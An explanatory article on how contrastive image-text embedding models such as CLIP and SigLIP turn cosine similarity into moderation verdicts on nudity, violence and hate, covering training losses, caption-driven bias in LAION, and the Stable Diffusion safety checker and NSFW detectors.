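# Contrastive embedding similarity as a value judgment about violence, sex and hate

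## What a joint embedding space is and how it is used to screen content

Contrastive image-text models are neural networks that place images and text in one mathematical space, where a computer can measure how near any image is to any phrase. The best-known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021 as a general tool for recognising and finding images. Many systems now also use CLIP and its successors to screen content. They measure how near an image is to a word such as "violent", "sexual" or "hateful", and act on the result.

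For example, a user might upload a photograph of a mother breastfeeding her baby to a photo-sharing site. Before anyone sees it, the site's software converts the photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a single score from that list and a stored list that represents the word "nudity". The site never shows the photograph if the score is above a limit that an engineer chose in advance; otherwise, everyone can see it. The calculation uses no rule about breastfeeding, and the site may not have one.

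A gate is a component that uses a score to let an item through, block it or redirect it, for instance to a human moderator. It can fail by stopping an item that should go through (a false block) or by letting through an item it should have stopped (a false pass). Something other than the score has to determine which items should go through. On Facebook and Instagram, a written rule does this. Meta's standard on adult nudity, as summarised by the Oversight Board (the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions), prohibits images of female nipples except in specified circumstances, which include breastfeeding. Under that rule, blocking a photograph of breastfeeding for nudity would be a false block.

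Errors of this kind happen. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted images about breast cancer, and Facebook's automated systems removed the post for nudity although the policy made an exception for breast cancer awareness. The software failed to detect the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese on the image. The Oversight Board overturned the removal. It noted that no human had been involved in the removal, and that inaccurate automation of a rule that treats male and female nipples differently affects women's freedom of expression most. OpenAI had not yet released CLIP, so the software was presumably another type of classifier, and the case is not evidence about embeddings. But the Board could call the removal a mistake only because the policy contained a written exception.

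### From pictures and words to numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent an image or a text. According to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), a model should give every input a list of the same length and place inputs with similar meanings near each other. Embeddings work much like map coordinates, which fix a town's position with two numbers and show which towns are neighbours, but they use far more numbers, 768 in that paper's model. Unlike latitude, a single number in an embedding usually means nothing on its own, and nobody assigns one of the 768 to nudity. The useful information is in the position as a whole, relative to other positions.

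An encoder is a network that computes an embedding, and a CLIP-style model has two. The image encoder converts the pixels of a picture into a single list of numbers that covers the mother, the baby, the armchair and the light from the window. The text encoder converts a word or sentence into a list of the same length. Because the lengths match, a computer can treat both lists as positions in one space, called the joint embedding space, and compare a picture with a sentence directly.

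Training places a photograph of a dog near the word "dog", which equal vector length alone would not do. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and adjusted both encoders until matching pairs lay close together and mismatched pairs far apart.

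The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Picture each embedding as an arrow that starts at zero. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For an image embedding *v* and a text embedding *t* the formula is

similarity(*v*, *t*) = (*v* · *t*) / (‖*v*‖ × ‖*t*‖)

The top line is the dot product, which is found by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adding up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, and each length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in its list.

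As a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose the breastfeeding photograph has the embedding (3, 4) and the word "nudity" has (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both arrows have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The phrase "a mother feeding her baby" has the embedding (5, 12), with length 13. Its dot product with the photograph is 15 + 48 = 63, so their similarity is 63 / (5 × 13), or about 0.97. The phrase "a parked car" has the embedding (4, −3). Its dot product with the photograph is 12 − 12 = 0, so their similarity is also 0. Doubling the photograph's embedding to (6, 8) would leave all three similarities unchanged, because similarity depends only on the arrows' directions.

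The photograph lies near both of the first two phrases, which is reasonable because both describe it. Whether it is blocked depends on the gate built around the encoders. A gate that holds only the word "nudity" and a limit of 0.9 blocks the photograph. With the same encoders, a gate that holds all three phrases and goes by the nearest one lets the same photograph through, by a margin of about a hundredth. The figure 0.96 is the cosine of an angle, not a probability, and it does not mean that the photograph is 96 per cent nude.

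### Any phrase can be a category

Before CLIP, an image classifier normally had a fixed list of categories, and its developers needed labelled examples for each one. A team that wanted to detect weapons had to gather pictures with and without weapons and pay people to label them. Those people needed instructions on whether things like kitchen knives and toy guns counted, so somebody had to write at least a rough definition of a weapon.

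CLIP can sort images into categories without labelled examples for the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A developer passes the name of each category through the text encoder and the image through the image encoder, then picks the category whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday objects and animals, and CLIP chose the right category for 76.2 per cent of the images. That equalled the original ResNet-50, a network trained on all of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

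With a zero-shot classifier, a moderation team can screen content by typing a phrase instead of collecting examples. Collecting examples of gore or sexual abuse is slow and distresses the people who label them, and some of the material is illegal to possess. If the policy changes, the team can change the phrase the same day. Running costs are also low, because the text encoder processes each phrase only once and the system reuses the stored result for every image. The chip maker Qualcomm offers a version of Google's SigLIP 2, one of CLIP's successors, for its own devices. Its *SigLIP2* page lists content moderation among the things the model can do "without any task-specific fine-tuning".

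The CLIP paper gives reasons to be careful about using a typed phrase in place of a definition. Single words can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for the crane used in construction and the bird, and "boxer" means a dog in a benchmark of pets, though a text encoder with no context could as easily place it among athletes. Radford and colleagues found that the text accompanying an image on the web is rarely a single word, and that putting the label in a sentence, "A photo of a {label}.", raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5 points. These gains show that how an image is classified depends partly on wording that has nothing to do with the image. Terms used in moderation can be ambiguous too, such as "shooting", which could describe a gunman, a basketball player or a fashion photographer.

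The method does not work for some categories. CLIP was poor at counting objects, and its performance could be close to random on unfamiliar tasks such as judging the distance to the nearest car. Radford and colleagues concede that many complex visual concepts are hard to specify through text alone. One of their examples is shoplifting. If a developer gives CLIP pictures from a department store and includes "shoplifter" among the categories, it will label some of the customers as shoplifters, even though a picture often doesn't show whether a person means to pay. As they write, "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". ImageNet accuracy is little guide to such cases, because almost everyone who knows dogs agrees on what a boxer is, while there is no comparable agreement about what is hateful.

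### Where the scores act, and which models produce them

Platforms now use similarity scores to label uploads, picture libraries use them to rank search results, and builders of training datasets use them to decide which pairs of image and text a new model will train on. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaCLIP 2* that the makers of LAION, a family of large open datasets, filtered their data with OpenAI's CLIP. A company that sells an image generator can use similarity scores to screen images before they reach the customer, and as a reward while training the generator. In an agentic system, where a model plans and acts over many steps with tools and memory, a score may determine which images or documents the model receives.

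The approach is five years old and still in wide use. *When Does Sharing Work?*, a November 2026 paper that extends SigLIP 2 to video and sound, calls this type of training "the dominant paradigm" for general-purpose visual representations. Google DeepMind released SigLIP 2 in February 2025. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) drew on a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the descriptions attached to images on web pages. The collection covers 109 languages, but they took 90 per cent of the training pairs from English pages. Meta's MetaCLIP 2 followed in July 2025. Chuang and colleagues built it using concept lists in more than 300 languages and alt-text in its original language, without machine translation. The content nearest the word for "nudity" could therefore differ between the two models, and between two languages within one model.

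Newer models accept more kinds of input. EmbeddingGemma 2, which Google released in October 2026, places text, images, audio and video in one space. Unlike models with two separate encoders, it passes an image through a vision encoder and then through the same central network as text. It still uses the same cosine formula. Schechter Vera and colleagues adjusted the training so that the scores would suit "threshold-based tasks", which suggests that they expect customers to set cut-offs. On 30 November Mistral, the French AI company, released Mistral Multimodal Embed, nicknamed Clipstral, an open model for images, video and text in many languages. Mistral compared it with 14 other open encoders, including SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2, EmbeddingGemma 2, PE-Core, TIPSv2, VideoPrism, C-RADIOv4 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding. OpenEmbed, a family of models with up to 9 billion parameters, followed a day later.

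OpenEmbed is unusual because its data and code are public along with the model. According to *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026), Google, Amazon and ByteDance sell access to leading embedding models without releasing the models themselves, while Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA let anyone download theirs but withhold the full data and recipes from the later stages of training. A site that screens photographs with one of these models can measure how close "nudity" lies to a breastfeeding picture, but it will find it much harder to learn why. Part of the reason may lie in another model. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 partly by pulling its embeddings towards those of a larger Google model, Gemini Embedding 2, so some items are close together in the small model because they were close together in the large one.

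### A verdict without a definition

People write rules about nudity and revise them over time. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes how Facebook began with a ban and, after years of controversy over what its systems took down, made exceptions for images of breastfeeding, childbirth and mastectomy scars, among others. One policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has a nudity label that covers non-sexual depictions of full or partial nudity, including artistic ones, and a breastfeeding photograph could well fall under it. The two sets of rules may therefore treat the same photograph differently, but anyone can read both to see where they differ, and a user whose picture is removed can dispute a specific clause.

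A text encoder converts the word "nudity" into a position in the embedding space, with no written definition of what the word covers. The filter sorts images into acceptable and unacceptable, as a written rule would, by checking whether each image is close enough to that position. The engineer who chose the word and the similarity threshold decided part of what counts as violent, sexual or hateful. So did the companies that gathered the training data, and so, without knowing it, did the millions of people who captioned pictures on web pages.

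## How contrastive training decides which images and words lie close together

People who caption pictures on web pages influence a nudity filter through a calculation that the training software repeats many thousands of times. Each time, the software takes a batch of images and their captions, measures how well the two encoders match each image to its caption, and adjusts both encoders slightly to improve the match. The only information about meaning that the software receives is which caption in the batch appeared with each picture and which ones did not.

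### One training step

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. The two encoders compute an embedding for every image and every caption, and the software scales each embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. Comparing every image with every caption gives a square table of about 1.07 billion similarities. Training raises the 32,768 similarities on the diagonal, which belong to pairs that occurred on the web, and lowers the rest, which belong to mismatched combinations.

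Cosines often differ by only a few hundredths, so the software first multiplies them by a number called the logit scale, whose inverse is the temperature. It then turns the scaled scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with another. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, a scale of about 14, which makes the right caption about twice as probable as the wrong one. At a scale of 100, it is about 148 times as probable. Training adjusts the scale along with the encoders, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

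For a batch of *N* pairs, where *xᵢ* is the embedding of image *i* and *yᵢ* that of its caption, the loss that training tries to reduce is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(s *xᵢ*·*yᵢ*) / Σₖ exp(s *xᵢ*·*yₖ*) ) + ln( exp(s *xᵢ*·*yᵢ*) / Σₖ exp(s *xₖ*·*yᵢ*) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for an image, and the right-hand one how well it picks the right image for a caption. Researchers call the loss a symmetric cross-entropy because it measures matching in both directions. A model that gave every option equal probability would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4, and one that gave every correct match a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

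The method treats every caption as wrong for every image but its own. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call this assumption "usually noisy and imperfect". If two breastfeeding photographs are in the same batch, training pushes each away from the other's caption, even when both captions suit both photographs.

Zhai and colleagues introduced SigLIP, the forerunner of SigLIP 2, which replaces the competition among captions with a separate yes-or-no question for each cell of the table: did this image and this caption occur together? Its loss is

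L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln σ( zᵢⱼ (s *xᵢ*·*yⱼ* + b) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a score into a probability, zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and b is a number that training adjusts. Almost all the answers are "no", so b starts at −10. The sigmoid loss did clearly better than softmax with batches below about 16,000 pairs, and the difference shrank as batches grew. Zhai and colleagues went as far as a million pairs and concluded that about 32,000 were enough.

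### What the ideal score measures

Over many batches, the pulls and pushes on an image and a phrase add up to something definite. Take one photograph *x* and *N* candidate captions. The true caption is a draw from p(y|x), the captions that people put beside such a picture. The others came with other images, so they are draws from p(y), the captions in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that caption *yᵢ* is the true one is proportional to p(yᵢ|x)/p(yᵢ). The softmax makes the same probability proportional to exp(g(x, yᵢ)), where g is the scaled similarity. The loss is lowest when the two agree, and since p(y|x) = p(x, y)/p(x), the ideal score is

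g(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant

The fraction is the rate at which the image and the text occur together, divided by the rate expected by chance. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. The PMI is 0 for a pair that occurs as often as expected by chance, positive for a more frequent pair and negative for a rarer one.

Both halves of the loss are necessary for this result. *OODBench* (2026), a paper about testing vision-language models on unusual images, gives the derivation for the image-to-caption half alone, which leaves an extra term that can vary from image to image. That term does no harm when a system chooses among labels for one picture, but it would distort a gate that compares many pictures with the one word "nudity". The caption-to-image half allows only a term that varies with the caption, so the two halves together leave only a constant. *Weighted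 Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states the result for the full symmetric loss. By the same reasoning, SigLIP's loss has the same target with a known constant, −ln(N − 1). For a batch of 32,768, that is −10.4, close to the starting value of b.

The average PMI over all pairs is the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about a caption from its image. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes CLIP's training as raising ln N − L, a lower bound on mutual information.

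Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 captions beside pictures of people in group A contain the word "criminal", compared with 1 in every 1,000 beside pictures of group B. The word's overall frequency and the constant are the same for both groups, so they cancel, and the ideal scores differ by ln 2, or 0.69. If the logit scale is at its cap of 100, the word's cosine similarity to group A's pictures is higher by about 0.007. Frequencies of 2 and 1 in a million would produce the same gap. This count also doesn't distinguish between captions about an arrest, a criminal lawyer and a wrongly convicted man, though a real text encoder processes the whole caption and can separate them to some extent.

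In the ideal case, then, closeness reflects how people caption pictures rather than how a word is defined. A breastfeeding photograph lies near "nudity" to the extent that people used that word beside such pictures more than beside others, whether they were describing the picture, selling it or complaining about it. People also leave out what they take for granted. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) cites work by Wolfe and Caliskan on "marking", the habit of naming someone's age, gender or race mainly when it departs from an assumed default. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP's marking reflects the language and society its training data came from.

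### What the idealisation leaves out

No real model fits the formula perfectly. Uesaka and colleagues show that embeddings of *d* numbers can reproduce a table of ideal scores exactly only if the table's rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in it, is at most *d* + 1. The true table could need as many patterns as there are distinct things in the world, so the encoders have to compress. When Uesaka and colleagues represented each image and text by a weighted set of points instead of a single point, training on only about 3 million pairs, the accuracy of simple classifiers built on the embeddings rose from 67.0 to 69.0 per cent, averaged over 13 benchmarks. The constant in the formula also causes problems in practice, because CLIP and SigLIP both place images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, which *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new domains,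 calls a "modality gap". A raw cosine of 0.25 means little unless one knows which scores are usual for that model.

A more basic difficulty is that almost every exact image-caption pair on the web occurs once, so counting exact pairs would yield nothing about group A and the word "criminal". The frequencies in the example can affect a model only because its encoders treat similar images alike and similar captions alike, and the derivation does not specify which similarities they will pick up. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) goes further and argues that learned representations need not capture PMI at all, partly because closer approximations to mutual information do not seem to improve representations, and because some newer methods do better than contrastive training without using mismatched pairs. The argument concerns models that learn from altered copies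 of the same image, without captions, so it applies only partly to CLIP. But it is a good reason to check whether co-occurrence predicts closeness in trained models.

### Counting the captions of LAION-400M

OpenAI never published CLIP's training data. LAION-400M is an imitation of it, with 400 million image-caption pairs from a public web crawl. Several CLIP-style models have trained on LAION-400M, so researchers can compare its captions with how close those models place images and words.

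Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed the PMI between pairs of words in these captions, using a vocabulary of 21,718 words. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and had a CLIP model name the object. The model's accuracy rose with the PMI of the two words, with a correlation of 0.97. It was 14 percentage points lower for the 5 per cent of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5 per cent with the highest. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely second object into real photographs had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.75. This tests the formula only indirectly, because the PMI is between two words in a caption rather than between an image and a text. But the results can't be explained simply by the model failing on rare words, because PMI already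 corrects for each word's frequency.

A more direct test requires knowing who is in the pictures, which alt-text often leaves out. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled the people in the images for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used an object detector to find 276.8 million people and kept the 199.9 million who appeared large enough to classify. Three vision-language models labelled samples of these people by perceived gender and by seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity. The researchers kept mainly the cases where all three models agreed, and used them to train the classifiers that labelled everyone else.

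They also had two people label 648 of the images by hand. The classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes chose a gender where the annotators chose "unclear". On race and ethnicity, its agreement with the annotators was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.65, so the classifier's racial labels are about as good as a human's, but humans don't judge race from photographs very consistently.

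Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the dataset. The share was 57 per cent higher for men, 51 per cent higher for people perceived as Black and 206 per cent higher for those perceived as Middle Eastern. It was 22 per cent lower for both White and East Asian people. A share 51 per cent higher means that the group and the words occur together 1.51 times as often as chance predicts, and PMI is the logarithm of this ratio. Crime words were therefore about 1.9 times as frequent beside Black people as beside White people, close to the twofold difference in the example above, and about 3.9 times as frequent beside Middle Eastern people. With a scale of 100, these ratios correspond to ideal cosine gaps of about 0.007 and 0.014.

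To see whether such imbalances carry over to the models, they took more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among the pictures captioned with it, then measured the model's gender bias as how much closer the word's embedding lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit on the share of women explained 57, 64 or 71 per cent of the variation in this bias, depending on which photographs they used to measure it. The highest figure came from photographs in LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though the fit was weaker with a second word list that contained more general adjectives. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation.

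This strongly supports the co-occurrence account, at least for gender, but does not prove cause, since nobody retrained a model on altered captions to see whether the distances between embeddings changed. The remaining 30 to 40 per cent may come from measurement error, the training process, or indirect links, where a word that rarely appears beside women often appears with another word that does. The comparison for race was inconclusive because too few of the category words occurred beside people who were not White. The imbalance in crime words by race is well measured in the captions, but its effect on the embeddings is only inferred from the result for gender.

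### Larger encoders, more data and different data

If captioning habits determine which images and words lie close together, changing the captions should matter more than enlarging the model. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation trained with the same loss on LAION data. They used a smaller encoder (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14), and two dataset sizes for OpenCLIP. The test images were about 11,000 face portraits from FairFace and about 4,900 pictures of people in everyday scenes from PATA. Among other probes, they recorded how often the label nearest an image was related to crime. They measured skew as the relative gap between two groups, so 0.5 means one gender got the label 50 per cent more often than the other.

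| Model and encoder | Training pairs | Gender skew, FairFace | Gender skew, PATA | Crime labels, share of FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 400 million, OpenAI | 1.19 | 1.09 | 8% |
| CLIP, larger | 400 million, OpenAI | 0.23 | 0.20 | 13% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 400 million, LAION | 0.45 | 1.86 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 400 million, LAION | 2.18 | 3.10 | 3% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 2 billion, LAION | 1.07 | 1.98 | 5% |
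| OpenCLIP, larger | 2 billion, LAION | 2.65 | 1.24 | 3% |

The larger encoder cut CLIP's gender skew by about four fifths, but raised gender skew in three of the four OpenCLIP comparisons. Moving from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs raised both gender skew and racial skew in crime labels, each in three of four comparisons. With 400 million pairs each, LAION data gave a higher gender skew than OpenAI's in three of four comparisons. The paper's abstract states the opposite, that LAION improves gender fairness, but its own table does not support this. Six models are a small sample, and a low skew does not mean a low error rate. The larger CLIP model attached crime labels to 13 per cent of the portraits, spread fairly evenly between men and women.

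Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without using harm labels. In one test, the model decides whether a celebrity is blond, and may rely on gender because few of the blond people are men. In another, it decides whether a car is an urban or a country type, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, can mislead it. The score is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with the hair score and 0.05 with the car score. For training set size, the correlations were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. In 26 comparisons where only the encoder's size changed, a larger encoder gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost an average of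 4.2 on cars, although the car score rose almost as often as it fell.

Sarridis and colleagues also credit curation, the selection of better training pairs, with a gain of up to 25 points. That figure comes from comparing the curated DFNDR-2B dataset (78.7 per cent on cars) with an unfiltered crawl of similar size (54.1 per cent). It seems to overstate the effect of curation, because DFN-2B, another curated set of the same size, reached 62.8 per cent, hardly more than the loosely filtered LAION-2B at 62.2 per cent.

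Both studies found that a larger encoder does not reliably help and that the source of the data matters. More data went with better worst-group accuracy in one study, but mostly with more skew in the other. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured how much closer one group lay to pleasant words and images than another did in 131 CLIP models. They found that the choice of dataset predicted this bias, while dataset size, number of parameters and architecture had no significant effect. Models trained on datasets filtered for high benchmark performance tended to show more bias.

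Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies define success differently. Hair colour and car type have right answers, and more examples, such as pictures of blond men, help a model find them. There is no right answer to whether a face looks criminal, so a larger sample of the same kind of captions only gives the model a more precise estimate of the same skewed frequencies. Selecting different captions changes those frequencies, but in whatever direction the selection favours. The DFN datasets, which a neural network filtered for quality, did well by one standard and badly by the other. Models trained on DFN-5B had the best average hair score of any dataset that Sarridis and colleagues ranked, but the DFN family had the strongest association with bias of any that Ghate and colleagues tested.

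## How a similarity score becomes a verdict of unsafe

Contrastive training teaches a model to score how similar an image is to a phrase, but it doesn't determine which scores make an image unsafe. The developer of a filter has to decide that, usually in one of three ways. The filter can compare an image with a list of labels and act on the closest one. It can compare the image with a single label, such as "nudity", and block the image if the similarity is above a threshold. Or the developer can collect images already sorted into safe and unsafe, and train a small classifier to tell their embeddings apart.

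### Choosing the nearest label

A filter with a label list multiplies each label's cosine similarity to the image by the logit scale and applies softmax, as the training software does with the captions in a batch. Suppose a photograph of a rugby match has a cosine of 0.24 with "a violent attack", 0.23 with "a street party" and 0.20 with "a family meal". At a scale of 100, softmax gives the labels about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. A lead of only 0.01 in cosine has produced what looks like strong evidence of a violent attack. If the developer adds the label "a rugby match" and its cosine is 0.25, it takes 66 per cent and "a violent attack" drops to 24 per cent, although the photograph's cosine with "a violent attack" is still 0.24.

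The percentages always add up to 100, so they only show how well each label fits the picture compared with the other labels. Even if none of the labels fit, one still scores highest. The developer therefore has to choose harmless labels as carefully as harmful ones, and include enough harmless labels to cover the ordinary pictures people upload.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2021 how much one missing label can matter. They gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace portraits and 21 labels: fourteen that combined "man" or "woman" with one of seven racial categories, three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, it put about 32.3 per cent of people aged 20 or under in the crime-related and non-human classes. When the researchers added the label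 "child", the share fell to about 8.7 per cent.

The change depended on age. The share fell from 35.0 to 4.3 per cent at ages 3 to 9, but only from 29.5 to 14.7 per cent at ages 10 to 19, perhaps because "child" fits teenagers less well. For people in their fifties it hardly moved, from 19.1 to 18.6 per cent. Children probably received crime and animal labels because the original list had no good label for them. Adding "child" improved the list but didn't change the model, so every portrait stayed as close to "criminal" as before. It also had almost no effect on the results for adults or on the differences between racial groups that the same test revealed. The researchers could identify the missing label only because FairFace records people's ages, which a stream of uploads does not.

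CLIP's accuracy depends just as much on the list of descriptions when the subject is harmless. Radford and colleagues tested it on 515 images from surveillance cameras, with at least six descriptions to choose from, and it picked the right one 91.8 per cent of the time. When they included a description that was almost right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a car park with a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1 per cent.

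A developer can also keep every label above a minimum probability, not just the most probable one. Radford and colleagues tried this with photographs of members of the US Congress and 300 occupations. With a minimum of 4 per cent, the leading labels included "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a minimum of 0.5 per cent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split among 300 labels would give each one 0.33 per cent, so the lower minimum let in labels barely above an even split.

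### One threshold per concept

With a threshold, each concept gets its own yes-or-no test, so rival labels don't affect the result. The safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released publicly in 2022, is a complete example with public code. It checks each generated image before the user sees it and replaces any image that fails with a black square.

The code, which Hugging Face (2023) publishes, has places for 17 concept vectors and 3 "special care" vectors, each with its own threshold. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding of the new image, and for each vector the checker calculates

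score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

The adjustment starts at 0. The checker scores the special-care vectors first and raises the adjustment to 0.01 if any of them scores above 0. Then it scores the 17 concepts and blocks the image if any of those scores is above 0. A special-care match never blocks an image by itself, but it makes the 17 concept tests stricter. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.195 with a concept whose threshold is 0.20 (both numbers are invented). It would normally score −0.005 and pass, but after a special-care match it would score 0.005 and the user would get the black square.

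An adjustment of 0.01 can matter because the margins are small. A log posted on Hugging Face gives the scores of two images that passed. The nearest concept fell short of its threshold by 0.033 for one image and 0.023 for the other. A special-care match would have used up nearly half of the second image's margin. In the ideal case, at a logit scale of 100, a cosine difference of 0.01 corresponds to people using a word 2.7 times as often beside one kind of picture as beside another. That is more than the difference in crime words between pictures of Black and White people in LAION-400M. Rounding can also decide a close case. The main version of the code rounds each score to three decimal places before testing it, while a second version in the same file does not. An image that exceeds a threshold by 0.0003 passes only in the version that rounds.

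People chose the thresholds. Lambert's model card passage, *Add safety module functionality to readme*, describes "a hand-engineered weight" for each NSFW (not safe for work) concept. Lambert explains that the concepts are "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, so the public has the vectors but not the words they represent. The passage also describes the checker as comparing class probabilities, but the code only subtracts thresholds from cosine similarities. The checker's own model card, as copied on Replicate's *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* page, has "More information needed" where the description and developer's name should be.

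*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), citing an analysis by Rando and colleagues, reports that the list covered sexual content but not violence. In that paper's own test, the checker blacked out 4,620 images, or 1.76 per cent of the total. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, but at least one was for the term "System Clock". In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes getting a black square for a picture of dolphins, and could only guess that the image was too close to one of the 17 concepts. The code identifies by number which concepts an image matched but returns only a yes or a no, and the number would have been little help without the concept's hidden name.

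Later safeguards also work at other stages. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released later in 2022, so that the generator would have less to imitate. A user in the forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2* reported that the usual software library did not attach the checker to the new version by default. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* page now describes safeguards from development to deployment, including the Internet Watch Foundation's hash list, which contains digital fingerprints of known criminal images. The list finds copies of images that people have already judged, so it doesn't depend on how close an image's embedding is to a word's.

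Developers can also ask a general vision-language model, which reads an image together with written instructions, whether the image is unsafe. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4V this way on 11 categories of unsafe content. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when asked only for "safe" or "unsafe", and 0.68 or 0.71 when the instructions also defined each category. Developers can therefore include a written definition directly in the decision, which a similarity threshold doesn't allow. But GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images, and researchers at the time preferred smaller classifiers for their speed. The 2022 checker also remains in circulation. Replicate's *nsfw-filter-custom* is a modified copy with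 an adjustable threshold. Raising that setting makes the ordinary tests looser, the opposite of raising the adjustment in the original code.

### Learning the boundary from examples

Stability AI used LAION's NSFW detector on its training data. The detector is a small neural network that takes an image embedding from one CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and returns a number from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). It learns the category from its own training examples rather than from a written concept prompt, so the developer has to decide which examples to collect, how to label them and what score counts as unsafe.

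A copy of the training script, in Hugging Face's *nsfw clip*, shows how coarse those labels can be. It loads embeddings from five folders, merges "porn", "sexy" and "hentai" (sexually explicit drawings in a Japanese style) into the unsafe class, and treats "neutral" and "drawings" as safe. Somebody decided to group "sexy" with "porn". The folder names also don't make clear where a breastfeeding photograph should go, so whoever filled the folders had to choose for each one or leave them all out.

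Similarity to words can also influence which images a detector is trained on. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes an earlier detector with the same five categories, built on another type of network. The team collected its training images by searching LAION-400M for pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords for each category. The detector therefore learned its categories partly from where CLIP had already placed those words.

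The team tested this earlier detector on 1,000 hand-checked images per category. It caught 96.45 per cent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 7.96 per cent of the safe ones. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) gives LAION's own figure of 96.1 per cent accuracy on 3,000 images for the detector that uses CLIP embeddings. These numbers look better than they would in use, because three fifths of the earlier detector's test images were unsafe. If only 3 per cent of a web collection were unsafe, then out of 1,000 images the earlier detector would catch 29 of the 30 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 77 of the 970 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the images it flagged would be harmless.

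The choice of cut-off visibly affected Stable Diffusion. According to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, version 2.0 trained on images filtered with a setting of 0.1, which excludes images the detector rates as even slightly likely to be unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to generate people. A few weeks later the company continued training with a setting of 0.98 and released the result as version 2.1. The detector was the same, but images that scored between 0.1 and 0.98 were now acceptable because users had complained about the generator.

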